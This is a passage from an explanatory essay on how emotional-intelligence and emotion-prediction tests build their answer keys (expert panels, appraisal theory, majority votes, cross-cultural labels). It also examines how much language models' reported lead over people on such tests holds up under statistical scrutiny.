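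If seven panel members choose the popular answer and the eighth knows of a study that contradicts it, discussion gives the eighth a chance to persuade the others, which a vote does not. A confident but mistaken colleague has the same chance. Lv and colleagues don't describe any comparable manuals for FACET's panel.

The MSCEIT 2 panel also removed questions without a clear answer. After 523 people took a pilot version, the researchers flagged eight questions that seemed unclear, badly worded or wrongly scored, and the panel dropped six. This makes the remaining answers easier to defend, but a question about the father with the pushchair would be an obvious one to remove, and many everyday situations are as mixed as his.

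Agreement on the emotion doesn't fully determine the scores either. Questions that showed short videos of faces turned out to be too easy, so the researchers made them harder by withdrawing the partial credit that the panel had given to some answers. Those answers then counted as wrong, although nobody had changed their mind about the faces.

### How a theory gives Alfonso relief

In *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, MacCann (2006) wanted an answer key that didn't depend on group judgement. She based the STEU on the psychologist Ira Roseman's appraisal theory so that she could explain why each answer was right. She and Roberts, one of the MSCEIT's critics, published the test in 2008.

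*Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* (Roseman, Spindel and Jose, 1990) presents an earlier version of the theory, with a chart in which each combination of appraisals leads to an emotion. Four appraisals are enough to identify Alfonso's emotion.

| Appraisal | Alfonso's case | Options ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the event fit what he wants? | Yes, he no longer has to work for an unpleasant person | Regret, sadness |
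| Is the outcome certain? | Yes, the supervisor has left | Hope |
| Does it bring a reward or end something bad? | It ends something bad | Joy |
| Who or what caused it? | Circumstances, as far as the item tells us | None |

The last appraisal would matter if the options were different. On the chart, a good outcome leads to pride if Alfonso brought it about himself, and to liking for another person if he credits it to them. The chart also includes how powerful he feels, but this doesn't affect relief.

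The choice between joy and relief therefore depends on one appraisal, and the words "unpleasant to work for" are the only evidence for it. If Alfonso had wanted the supervisor's job, the departure would also offer a possible reward, and hope would become a good answer. The item doesn't mention this ambition, so the derivation assumes he has none.

The full 42-question test, in the supplement *Assessing EI*, includes two more versions of Alfonso's problem with the same five options. In one, Eve's irritating neighbour moves to another state. The other has no characters or setting and asks what people feel when an unwanted situation "becomes less likely or stops altogether". In *Test of Understanding Emotions*, Mohoric used the same theory to build another 42-item test, with three situations for each of 14 emotions. Her summary of the theory lists seven appraisals, including the four in the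 table.

### Does a theory key only reward agreement with the theory?

The version without characters is close to a definition of relief in Roseman's theory, so a student who had memorised the chart could answer it without knowing anything about people. Someone who understood people well might lose marks for disagreeing with Roseman. Mayer and colleagues made a similar objection in 2025, writing that not everyone will accept a given theory as the best one, and that even good theories fit the evidence imperfectly, so some answers may be wrong.

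Roseman and colleagues tested the theory against people's real experiences, so the key is not entirely circular. They asked 161 people, mostly students, to recall two emotional events each and answer 44 questions about how they had appraised each one. Each participant received one of eight pairs of emotions, so only about 20 people would have recalled joy and relief.

Their answers broadly supported the distinction that decides Alfonso's case. Joy was linked more to gaining something good, and relief more to avoiding something bad. The link was weaker for relief, perhaps because people are also relieved when they don't lose something good, such as a relative's health.

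Another failed prediction was that people feel relief when they are certain of an outcome. Participants instead described the events behind their relief as uncertain. Roseman and colleagues suspected that they had treated two moments as one. One woman was scared when she overheard relatives saying that her mother might have cancer, and relieved when tests showed that her mother didn't have it. Her ratings indicated a lot of uncertainty, which fits the fear better than the relief. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers came up with it only after seeing the results.

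Some of the STEU's answers have weaker support than Alfonso's. In one item, Penny's hockey team trains hard and wins the championship, and the options include pride and joy. Pride fits the theory better because Penny helped her team win. But people in the 1990 study often saw themselves as the cause of events that brought them joy, which the theory hadn't predicted. Roseman and colleagues suggested that the emotion may depend on whether people focus on the event or on their own part in it. If so, Penny might feel joy while looking at the trophy and pride while remembering the training, and nothing in the item shows which she is doing.

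The theory has also changed, and an answer key can change with it. In 1984 Roseman held that surprise came from extreme uncertainty. The recalled events instead supported unexpectedness, which is now one of the seven appraisals that Mohoric lists. One STEU question asks when surprise is most likely and offers "unexpected", "unfamiliar" and "unusual" events as separate options. The later theory clearly favours "unexpected", whereas the 1984 version would have been much less help in choosing.

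*Relief in everyday life*, a separate study that collected 1,835 first-person reports, noted that people seem to use the word "relief" both when something unpleasant is over and when they realise that things could have been worse. Alfonso's case is a good example of the first.

However, this evidence and the 1990 study both start with people who felt relief and work back to the situation, while the STEU question starts with the situation. Suppose 100 people like Alfonso each have an unpleasant supervisor who leaves, and 50 of them mainly feel joy, 40 relief and ten something else. All 40 who feel relief would describe something unpleasant ending, as the theory predicts, but "relief" would still be the wrong answer to what Alfonso most likely feels.

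To check the answer key properly, researchers would have to find people whose unpleasant supervisors had left and ask what they felt. Roseman did start from situations in a 1983 study, changing details of short stories and asking participants how strongly the characters would feel various emotions. But those participants were observers, so their answers again reflect majority opinion. Roseman and colleagues acknowledged that such studies can't prove that the same links between situations and emotions hold in real life.

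Researchers have also tested whether STEU scores are related to anything outside the theory. *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence (EI)* compared the STEU and a companion test on managing emotions with the MSCEIT. Only the STEU and the MSCEIT's understanding branch were significantly related to general intelligence. More intelligent people therefore tended to agree with Roseman's chart more often, which would be odd if the chart were arbitrary.

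A simpler explanation, though, is that some people may do well on the STEU because they know exactly how "relief" differs from "joy". MacCann found that scores were strongly related to vocabulary in a sample of 207 psychology students. The scores also predicted the students' psychology grades after she allowed for vocabulary and personality, but a psychology grade is a slightly questionable way to validate a test based on a psychological theory. Among 149 volunteers from the general public, people with higher scores were less anxious. In a later sample of 181 students, the scores were unrelated to loneliness, life satisfaction or stress.

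The objection is therefore partly right. Evidence from outside the theory can show that an answer is wrong, and people's real experiences give some support to the distinction between joy and relief. But nobody seems to have checked the individual answers against people who were in those situations. Until someone does, a high score mainly shows agreement with Roseman's theory.

### When the story shows the feeling

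GEMOK-Blends, a Geneva test of emotion knowledge, also takes its answers partly from theory, but it gives the reader much more information. It has 20 stories, each about 100 to 140 words long (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*). The main character feels two emotions, either together or one after the other, and the test-taker chooses the best of five pairs.

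The stories contain cues to five components of emotion: how the character appraises the event, what the emotion feels like, what the character wants to do, how the character's face and behaviour express the emotion, and what happens in the body. Theory and earlier research show which combinations of cues usually go with each emotion. The correct answer is the pair of emotions whose usual combinations of cues match the story.

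In one story, Rachel goes to see her favourite band with her best friends. She feels like singing and dancing (a cue to what she wants to do), laughs with her friends (an expressive cue), and feels her heart beat faster when the singer starts her favourite song (a bodily cue). Then she closes her eyes and wishes the moment could last forever. The answer options include "happiness and pleasure", "joy and pride", and "joy and sadness".

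The story shows what Rachel feels and nearly states it by mentioning that she enjoys the atmosphere, so this isn't emotion prediction as defined here. Even if the concert were left out, a reader could tell from the laughter and the closed eyes that she was having a good time. If those cues were removed instead, the reader would have to work out what hearing her favourite song among friends meant to her, knowing only that it was happening.

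Language models outscore the original human samples on both the STEU and GEMOK-Blends, but only the STEU mainly tests inferring emotions from situations. A model could do well on GEMOK-Blends by also recognising signs of emotion, and the total score doesn't separate the two skills.

### Asking the person concerned

The most natural answer key seems to be the report of the person who felt the emotion. Only Alfonso would know whether he had hoped for the supervisor's job. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who developed the MSCEIT, tried this on an earlier test by comparing people's judgements of a photographed face with what the person in the photograph reported feeling.

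They later dropped it for two reasons. It works for only some questions, since nobody can report what an invented character felt or which emotions combine to make a more complex one. Some people also react in unusual ways, so their reports are a poor standard for marking other people's answers.

The second reason applies only if the question is about what people typically feel, because only then can an unusual reaction make the answer key wrong. If the question is about what this particular person felt, an unusual answer is still correct, and a test-taker who misses it has made a mistake, though perhaps an unavoidable one.

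People reporting their own emotions may also forget, choose the more flattering word, or combine two moments in one answer, as the woman whose mother was having tests did. But for real events, such as those in CAREBench, the person who lived through them can provide evidence that none of the other sources has.

### If a situation has no single emotion

All four sources assume that there is a correct emotion. Psychological constructionism, whose leading proponents include James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, casts doubt on that assumption. As Bonard and Cortal describe the view, feelings vary continuously in how pleasant and how activating they are, with no natural borders between emotions. People learn from their culture how to divide this range into categories such as joy and relief, and people with different upbringings may divide it differently.

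This goes further than the variation appraisal theory already allows, which more detail can resolve. In Bonard and Cortal's example, a mouse in the kitchen frightens Sam and angers Maria, but a sentence about how each of them sees the mouse would explain the difference.

More detail might not settle which emotion Alfonso feels. If we knew everything about his situation and could tell that he felt good and less tense than before, we could rule out sadness and regret. Relief might also seem more plausible than joy, since it is usually calmer. But if there is no natural boundary between the two, whether his feeling counts as relief depends on the categories he has learned and how he applies them that day. Two people could have the same feeling and label it differently without either being mistaken.

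The challenge also applies to expert and majority keys. In 2001 Mayer and colleagues supported their keys partly with Paul Ekman's research, which suggested that people everywhere recognise the same emotions in faces. If emotion categories differ between communities, a majority key still records how one community would label a situation, but it has much less authority for anyone outside that community.

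Psychologists haven't settled this dispute. Bonard and Cortal think the rival theories can be combined, because appraisal theory concentrates on what triggers an emotional episode and constructionism on how people experience and categorise the feeling. On a combined view, there could be a definite answer to how Alfonso appraised the supervisor's departure even if the best word for his feeling remained open.

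Test builders reply more practically that their questions are about what a character is likely to feel, not what the character must feel. On the STEU, test-takers choose which of five emotions is "most likely to result from that situation". Relief can be the most likely emotion even if some people in Alfonso's position would feel joy and a few would be sorry to see the supervisor go. In 2001, Mayer and colleagues argued similarly that their own test's consensus doesn't mean there is only one way to feel, but that it helps to know how most people would respond.

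It is reasonable to define the correct emotion as the most likely one, but the answer then depends on how often people feel each emotion in that situation, and on which people are considered. It also depends on the options, since the most likely of five emotions may not be the most likely of 62.

It also makes answer keys based on theory less independent. Roseman's chart can predict that relief is the most common reaction, but only reports from people in Alfonso's position can confirm it. Those people have to mean roughly the same thing by "relief", so the constructionist objection still applies when researchers count the reports.

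An answer key with only one correct emotion also doesn't show how common the other emotions would be. If 45 of 100 people in Alfonso's position felt relief and 40 felt joy, "joy" would score zero. It would also score zero if 90 felt relief and only five felt joy, though it would then be a much worse answer.

Finally, the most likely emotion for people in general may not be the most likely for a particular person. The STEU item leaves out Alfonso's ambitions and his history with the supervisor, so test-takers can only judge what a typical employee would most likely feel.

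## How much do careful judges disagree, and what does that do to a score?

For EmoScene, a test from April 2026, three English teachers separately judged which of eight emotions a character felt in each of 4,731 short scenes. They agreed only moderately, and the language models tested matched their answers rather poorly. Some of the models' errors are probably the same kind of disagreement the teachers had with one another. Two statistics, kappa and F1, help show how much this matters.

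### Kappa and F1

Suppose two judges read 100 scenes and say whether the character feels trust. Both say yes to 20 scenes and both say no to 60. On the other 20 they differ, with each of them saying yes alone ten times. They agree on 80% of the scenes, but some of that is luck. Each says yes 30% of the time, so even if they answered at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of scenes. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

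κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare emotions. Suppose two judges read 100 scenes. Both say yes to four, both say no to 90, and each alone says yes to three of the other six. They agree 94% of the time, but kappa is only 0.54, because two people who nearly always say no will usually agree whatever they are reading.

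F1 deals with the same problem when researchers compare a model with an answer key. Say the key has trust in 20 of 100 scenes, and the model says yes to 30, of which 15 are right. Its precision, the share of its yes answers that are correct, is 0.5. Its recall, the share of the key's 20 that it found, is 0.75. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

This model labels 80 of the 100 scenes correctly. A model that always answers no also gets 80 right, but its F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the emotions.

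### Three teachers and 4,731 scenes

For *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026), Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write EmoScene's stories from a database that links events to feelings, bodily symptoms and actions. In one story, Sue orders an album online, taps her fingers on the table, keeps checking the delivery status, and plays the album as soon as it arrives. The answer key lists anticipation and joy. They told GPT-4o to show the emotion without naming it, so many scenes include physical signs such as damp hands or tense muscles. Because these signs can reveal the emotion, EmoScene, like GEMOK-Blends, is only partly a test of predicting emotion from the situation.

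The eight labels are anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust, which come from the psychologist Robert Plutchik. The teachers could choose several for each scene, and a label went into the answer key if at least two of the three chose it. They reported spending two to five minutes on a typical scene, which adds up to more than 150 hours each. Their average kappa was 0.43, and for trust it was 0.27.

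| Model | Macro-F1 | Single labels right | All eight labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.500 | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.472 | 83.9% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.451 | 79.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.437 | 70.9% | 10.3% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.431 | 83.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.428 | 76.0% | 14.1% |

These are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show how much a result depends on the measure. The average scene has only 1.54 of the eight emotions, so a model that answered no for every emotion would get 81% of single labels right. That would beat three of the six models, and a score of 84% is only about three points higher.

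Kotaprolu and colleagues count 1,165 scenes with one emotion and 44.9% with several, which leaves about 30% with none. If those counts are right, a model that answered no to every emotion would get all eight labels right more often than any model in the table (last column). Voting on each label separately can easily leave a scene with no emotion in the answer key. If one teacher chooses sadness, another anger and the third disgust, no emotion gets two votes.

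Kotaprolu and colleagues also adjusted the models' answers using statistics on how common each emotion is in EmoScene and which emotions tend to occur together. This raised Qwen's macro-F1 from 0.428 to 0.479 by moving its answers closer to the teachers' labelling habits, without improving its inferences from the scenes.

The most common error by Gemma-2-9B, the best of the six models, was missing trust, which it did in 1,629 scenes. In one such scene, Edna stands with her football team before a match, jaw clenched, listening closely to the captain's strategy. The answer key lists anticipation and trust. The model answered only anticipation, reasoning that her behaviour might show respect or determination and that nothing directly suggested trust. Kotaprolu and colleagues count this as a failure to read the relationship. But the teachers' agreement about trust was low, and the key doesn't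 show whether a vote was 2–1 or unanimous, so one teacher may have given the same answer as the model.

### Who counts as an expert

Kotaprolu and colleagues call the teachers expert annotators. The teachers are trained to read English closely and had labelled texts before. The psychologists and psychotherapists on FACET's panel know far more about emotional disorders and how people talk when something is wrong. That knowledge may not help with Edna, where the difficulty is deciding how much a steady gaze at the captain implies. It might help more with a widower who feels nothing at the funeral, since a lay reader could think he is indifferent.

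We don't know whether clinicians would agree with one another more than the teachers did, because nobody seems to have given both groups the same scenes.

Other researchers use "expert" even more loosely. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) describe the labels in *CEI* as expert annotation, but the annotators were 15 undergraduates who had attended two 20-minute training sessions. *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) checked a test with "three experts known for their high EI", which is close to assuming what the test was meant to measure. When a test's builders say that experts wrote the answer key, it's worth finding out who the experts were, how many judged each scene, and whether they judged it alone.

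### The highest score a model could get

If 60% of careful judges would choose emotion A for a scene, 30% would choose B and 10% would choose C, two judges picked at random would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

Now suppose a test builder hires three judges and takes the majority answer. The majority chooses A with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65%, B about 22% of the time, and C about 3%. In the remaining 11% of cases, all three judges differ and someone has to break the tie.

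A model that always answers A does as well as anyone can from the scene alone, because A is the most likely answer. But it matches a randomly chosen judge only 60% of the time. The table compares this with other rates, assuming the builder breaks ties at random.

| Who is compared with what | How often they match |
|---|---|
| A random judge with another random judge | 46% |
| A new judge with the majority of three others | 49% |
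| The model with a random judge | 60% |
| The model with the majority of three judges | 68% |
| One of the three judges with the majority they voted in | 71% |

The best achievable score on a test of such scenes is therefore about 68%. A model that scored 55% would be fairly close to that limit and ahead of a typical new judge. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the model would need information about the particular three judges the builder hired. It might have seen the answers during training, for example.

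If every judge would give the same answer to every scene, the limit is 100%. A model that scores 55% then misreads nearly half of the scenes, even though people find them obvious, and a score of 95% is good but still below the limit. Real tests contain both kinds of scene. With equal numbers of each, the limit would be about 84%.

Hiring more judges raises the limit but doesn't increase agreement among them. With 21 judges, A would get the most votes about 92% of the time, so the model that always says A would score about 92%. But 40% of careful judges would still answer B or C, so a high score on such a test mainly shows that the model can identify the most popular reading.

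Chun and colleagues published how their students voted, which makes it possible to apply this to real data. In each of their 300 scenes someone makes an indirect remark, such as "That's certainly one approach", and three students judged what the speaker felt. This is closer to detecting hidden emotion than to predicting it, and it is hard. All three students agreed on 43 scenes, two agreed on 163, and on 94 they all differed. Kappa was 0.21. (Values between 0.20 and 0.40 are common in emotion labelling, according to a survey that Chun and colleagues cite.)

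The best of seven models, Llama-3.1-70B, matched the key on 25% of the scenes. Chun and colleagues compare this with 54% for people, but 54% is the share of scenes on which exactly two of the three students agreed, not a measure of accuracy. The students matched the key 61% of the time on average, which overstates their accuracy because they had voted on the key themselves.

Pairs of students agreed only 32% of the time. By the reasoning above, a new student would probably have matched the key slightly more often than that. So the best model was still behind people, but perhaps by ten percentage points rather than 29.

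Even so, the models did poorly. The answer key has "surprise" for 23% of the scenes, so a model that gave that answer every time would have beaten six of the seven models. Some of the low scores are partly due to format, because Chun and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it. That happened to 28% of GPT-5-mini's answers. The model scored 19% overall, but about 26% on the answers the software could read.

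### Why judges disagree

In one of Chun and colleagues' scenes, two siblings usually share the cooking and chores. Lately one of them has been cancelling plans, and tonight, just before dinner, wants to go out with friends. The other says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again." The three students who judged the speaker's emotion chose sadness, surprise and joy. An adjudicator settled on sadness because resentment seemed to be building.

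Judges can disagree about a scene like this for at least five reasons, and better labelling removes only some of them.

**Near-synonyms.** With a longer list of emotions, one judge might have chosen resentment and another annoyance while meaning much the same thing. Test builders can fix this by merging labels or accepting either one, which would also help with FACET's separate entries for embarrassment and humiliation. Neither fix would have helped much here. Plutchik's wheel places similar emotions side by side, and 31.4% of the students' disagreements were between neighbours, close to the 28.6% expected by chance.

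**Mixed feelings.** The speaker may be both sad and angry, and judges who can choose only one emotion have to drop the other. EmoScene's format solves this by letting judges choose several, at least if they agree on how strong a feeling must be before it counts.

Judges may disagree because the scene leaves out facts about the speaker, such as whether they love cooking or have been hoping for a quiet evening. One judge imagines a tired person at the stove, and another imagines someone who now gets to choose the film. Adding more judges would only measure how often people imagine each version. The writer could add a sentence that supplies the missing fact, but that would improve the scene rather than the labelling.

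Judges can disagree because they read the event differently. The word "again", for example, could be a reproach or a plain statement about last night. Discussion helps if one judge has overlooked something. If both readings fit the text, a panel can still discuss them until it agrees on one, but another panel might choose the other.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. The student who chose joy may have taken "it's fine" literally or been in a hurry. Clear instructions, practice and extra judges all reduce this kind of error.

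Chun and colleagues checked for carelessness by looking for students who gave the same emotion to more than 80% of scenes, answers that took less than three seconds or more than ten minutes, and contradictions such as joy together with a very unpleasant rating. These checks caught 2.6% of the 900 answers, far too few to account for disagreement between 68% of pairs. However, they would miss a student who skimmed each scene in 15 seconds. The students also had no practice round with feedback, and an introductory overview wrongly implied that they should judge the listener.

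Chun and colleagues give another reason to think the disagreement isn't just noise. In 34 of the 94 scenes on which all three students chose different emotions, all three still rated the feeling as unpleasant. But most ratings in the whole set were on the unpleasant side, so three unrelated ratings would often match too, which weakens this evidence.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by asking the same judges the same questions a few weeks later. A careless judge would often change their answer, while one who heard a reproach in the word "again" would probably hear it a second time.

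### Scores that keep some of the disagreement

Some test builders have test-takers rate the intensity of several emotions instead of choosing a single correct one. Wang and colleagues took this approach in SECEU, a set of 40 short scenes. In one, a model aeroplane falls a minute after take-off, and the woman who built it finds a part she could improve. Test-takers divide ten points among four emotions. The answer key is the average response of 541 students aged 17 to 30: expectant 3.56, excited 3.09, joyful 1.78 and frustrated 1.57.

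The score for each scene is the distance between the answer and the key:

d = √(sum of the squared differences)

Someone who sees mainly frustration and answers 2, 2, 1 and 5 is off by 1.56, 1.09, 0.78 and 3.43, which gives a distance of 4.0. An answer of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives a distance of 0.8. Wang and colleagues averaged the distances over all 40 scenes and converted the result to an "EQ", set so that the average student gets 100 and each standard deviation closer to the key adds 15 points. The students' average distance was 2.79, with a standard deviation of 0.82. In 2023, GPT-4 had an average distance of 1.89. Its EQ was therefore 117, higher than that of 89% of the students. Several other models of that time could not complete the test.

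The averaging is a problem because when people give different answers, their average is fairly even across the emotions, and an even answer then lands close to it. Someone who gave every emotion 2.5 points without reading the scene would be only 1.7 from the aeroplane key. On the other scene that Wang and colleagues print in full, about a woman with a tumour that doctors probably can't cure, the distance would be 1.1. If the remaining 38 scenes were similar, this person would have an EQ of about 125, roughly equal to the best of the 541 students.

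The check with the three experts has a related weakness. Each expert beat at least 73% of the students, and together they beat 99%, apparently after Wang and colleagues averaged their answers. But averaging almost any three people's answers would bring the result closer to the group average.

An average also combines how many students saw an emotion with how prominent they thought it was. The 3.56 for "expectant" could mean that nearly all the students thought she was somewhat expectant, or that a third of them thought she felt little else and the others disagreed. And because the points always add up to ten, the tumour and a flat tyre could get the same division between "helpless" and "sad", even if the tumour caused much stronger feelings.

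*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, describes how another test, EQ-Bench, changed this design. EQ-Bench uses more complex dialogues, originally 60 of them. Test-takers rate each emotion separately from 0 to 10 with no fixed total, so a high rating for one emotion doesn't require lower ratings for the others. The survey calls the reference answers "expert-chosen", but the test's author chose them.

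EvalScope's *EQ-Bench* page describes the scoring rule for the second version, which has 171 questions. The rule passes small differences from the key through an S-shaped curve, so the penalty for being one point off is much less than a fifth of the penalty for being five points off. This is reasonable, since few people could justify choosing a 6 over a 7. The rule also sets the scale so that random answers score zero on average, which removes most of the reward for guessing.

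An answer key written by one author can't show how much judges disagree, and kappa can't be calculated for a single judge. If the author rates a jealous friend's anger 8 and most readers would rate it 4, the score doesn't reveal the difference. EQ-Bench now lists the rating test as "Legacy". In the current version, a language model compares the contestants' replies in difficult role-plays, without a fixed key.

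Answer keys that allow several labels, such as EmoScene's, represent mixed feelings better than keys that force a single choice. But they don't show how strong each feeling is, and taking the majority vote hides how much the judges disagreed.

The fullest alternative is to keep every vote. If 60% of judges choose A, 30% B and 10% C, the ideal answer is those three percentages, and a model loses more marks the further its percentages are from them. A model that assigns 100% to A no longer gets full marks. Chun and colleagues released all 900 of their students' labels partly so that others could score models this way.

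Keeping the votes is expensive, though, because it takes many judges to measure the split accurately. Three judges can only produce shares of zero, a third, two-thirds or one, and in the example above they would be unanimous 24% of the time, making a contested scene look settled. Getting the 60% right to within ten points, 19 times out of 20, would take about 92 judges per scene, or 27,600 labels for 300 scenes. A careless vote also counts as much as a thoughtful one, and a 50–50 split between joy and sadness looks the same whether the judges thought the character felt both or disagreed about which one she felt.

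### The same question in six countries

The judges so far have come from roughly the same population. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) put the same 400 questions to people in the United States, Mexico, Germany, Ethiopia, India and the United Arab Emirates. The questions describe everyday events, such as not tipping a waiter or wearing black to a wedding, without using emotion words. They ask how "you" would feel, so the judges imagine themselves in the situation.

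The team wrote the questions in English, machine-translated them into Arabic, Amharic, German, Hindi and Spanish, and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five native speakers in each country then labelled the questions, choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt and neutral. The majority answer became the correct answer for that country. If five people produced no majority, two more voted.

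The six countries' answer keys often differ. The Emirati key matches the Ethiopian and German keys on 55% of the questions each, the highest rate for any two countries. The German and Indian keys match on only 29%. Failing to tip a waiter is labelled as guilt in the American, Mexican, Ethiopian and Indian keys and as neutral in the German and Emirati ones. A marriage that parents arrange without asking their child is labelled as anger in the American and Emirati keys and as neutral in the other four.

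GPT-4 answered "anger" to the marriage question for all six countries, even though the prompt specified where "you" live. Naming the country in an English prompt raised its accuracy by at most six percentage points, from 48% to 54% for Ethiopia. GPT-4 scored 40% for India, and no model scored above 41%.

The German results need more caution. The German answer key is "neutral" for 87% of the questions, including the one about getting into medical school, where the answer for the other five countries is joy. A model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 87%, while the best actual score was 72%, by the small model Ministral-8B. Belay and colleagues suggest that models represent some cultures better than others, and Germany is among the higher-scoring countries when the prompt is in English and names no country. But a model can do well on the German questions simply by answering "neutral"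 often.

It's also unclear how much of the 87% reflects German culture. Germans presumably enjoy getting into medical school, so the annotators may have taken "neutral" to mean "no strong feeling", or a few people with that habit may have labelled much of the set. In the earlier example with A, B and C, two panels of three judges from the same population would produce the same key only 54% of the time, about the same as the closest pairs of countries here. Not all of the 400 questions are that contested, so culture probably explains a good deal of the difference, but a second German panel would show how much.

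Back-translation can't detect this kind of change. "You did not tip the waiter" can be translated into German and back unchanged, even though the label shifts from guilt to neutral. The check compares only the wording, but the guilt depends on whether diners in that country think they owe a tip.

The labels can also be hard to translate. Belay and colleagues note that Amharic has no exact word for "surprise", so an answer key that uses it may not translate well into Amharic, even where people would react in the same way. They translated only the questions and had each country's judges label them from scratch. Back-translation supports the wording of FACET's scenes, but unless separate panels of Chinese and English readers label them, some of the difference between a model's scores in the two languages could come from the answer key.

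## Do models outscore people on emotion tests written for people?

Tests that psychologists wrote for people come with human scores, which FACET's prediction items lack. Language models have beaten the average person on several of these tests. That result is fairly solid, but it is less clear that a model's score means what the same score would mean for a person.

### Six models and five tests

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five tests of emotional intelligence to six models, ten times each in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that validated the tests.

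The models' lead was largest, at 26 to 30 percentage points, on the three tests about handling emotions. In one item from these tests, Surbhi starts a new job where nobody is very friendly, and the test-taker decides whether he should make an effort to talk to people, concentrate on his work, see his own friends or leave. The lead was 18 points on each of the other two tests, in which the test-taker identifies what a character feels. These are the STEU, whose answers come from Roseman's appraisal theory, and GEMOK-Blends, which has longer stories full of visible signs of emotion.

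| Test-taker | STEU | GEMOK-Blends |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | 85% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81% | 90% |
| Copilot 365 | 78% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 72% | 80% |
| Average of the six models | 78% | 85% |
| People in the original studies | 60% | 67% |

Schlegel and colleagues had committed in advance only to testing ChatGPT-4, once per test. It had the lowest average of the models on both of these tests, so adding the others made the models' lead over people look bigger. ChatGPT-4's own lead on the STEU was 12 points.

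The average model scored about 1.4 standard deviations above the human mean on the STEU. If the human scores were normally distributed, roughly 8% of test-takers would still have outscored the average model on that test, and about 16% would have done so on GEMOK-Blends.

Models may lose marks for reasonable answers. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study by Dalal and others in which people rated the plausibility of some of a model's "wrong" STEU answers, and some of them seemed reasonable. But people who take the STEU may also lose marks for reasonable answers, so counting such answers as correct wouldn't necessarily widen the models' lead.

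### Which people, and how many models?

The human STEU score comes from 200 Australian undergraduates with an average age of 21. The GEMOK-Blends score comes from 180 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Neither group represents the general public, and they may have been bored or in a hurry.

Schlegel and colleagues' later data suggest that the people compared with the models weren't unusually weak. In the second half of the project, 94 adults from Britain and the United States took a 19-question version of the STEU and averaged 63%, and another 91 averaged 68% on GEMOK-Blends.

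Comparing models with a different sample of people changes the result more. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested models between June and November 2024. GPT-4o scored 80% on the STEU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%. The comparison group, 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, averaged 71%, so GPT-4o was clearly ahead, Claude barely ahead and Gemini level.

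The students' score comes from *Emotional Intelligence as Assessed by Situational Judgment and Emotion Recognition Tests* (MacCann, Pearce and Roberts, 2011), which used a revised version of the test. That version has 25 of the original questions, chosen because people who got them right also tended to do well overall, and 15 new ones, written mainly to cover fear, anger and sadness better. The comparison is fair only if the models took that version too. Two groups of Australian students averaged 60% and 71% on different versions of the test, so the size of a model's lead may depend a good deal on which questions the test includes.

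Schlegel and colleagues' significance test for the STEU has 258 degrees of freedom, which is 200 people plus 60 model runs minus two. They tested only six models, so they must have counted each model's ten runs as separate test-takers. But a second run of the same model is more like the same student retaking the same test. DeepSeek V3 got exactly 18 of the 20 GEMOK-Blends questions right on every run, so its last nine runs added almost no information about it.

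Counting the 60 very similar model runs as six test-takers lowers the t statistic, which measures the gap relative to its uncertainty, from 10.5 to about 3.4 on the STEU and from 7.6 to about 2.5 on GEMOK-Blends. Both leads remain statistically significant. The published effect sizes also shrink a little if the gap is divided by the spread among people alone, rather than by a spread that includes the model runs. On the STEU, the effect size falls from 1.54 standard deviations to the 1.4 above.

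Even six may be too high a count of independent models, because they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an intraclass correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Copilot also runs on OpenAI's models, so it is hardly independent of the two ChatGPT entries.

The number of questions limits the result more than the number of runs does. By the formula used for FACET's 60 items, a score of 78% on 42 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, and a score of 85% on 20 questions has a margin of about 16 points. Eighteen points on GEMOK-Blends amounts to fewer than four questions.

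### Had the models seen the questions before?

All the STEU questions have been publicly available online for years, so they may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with the answers. Schlegel and colleagues don't mention this among their study's limitations.

Their results contain some evidence against simple recall. A model that had memorised the answers should score close to 100%, and none did. The questions that people found hard also tended to be the ones that models got wrong, with a correlation of 0.46 across 105 questions from the five tests. Someone reciting answers would have no particular reason to stumble where people stumble. (A badly worded question or a doubtful answer in the key would trip up both, however, so this is weaker evidence that models and people reason alike.)

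The models' lead also isn't concentrated on the openly available tests. The models led by 30 points on the regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, one of the tests on handling emotions, whose questions are under copyright. But copyright doesn't guarantee that the questions stayed out of the training data, and telling a healthy way of coping from an unhealthy one may be easier for a model than telling relief from joy.

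Partial memory is harder to rule out. A model might not have memorized the answer to the question about Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor leaves, but it might have been trained on enough discussions of the test to pick "relief" only when something bad ends. That would help on several questions without producing a perfect score.

### When ChatGPT writes the test

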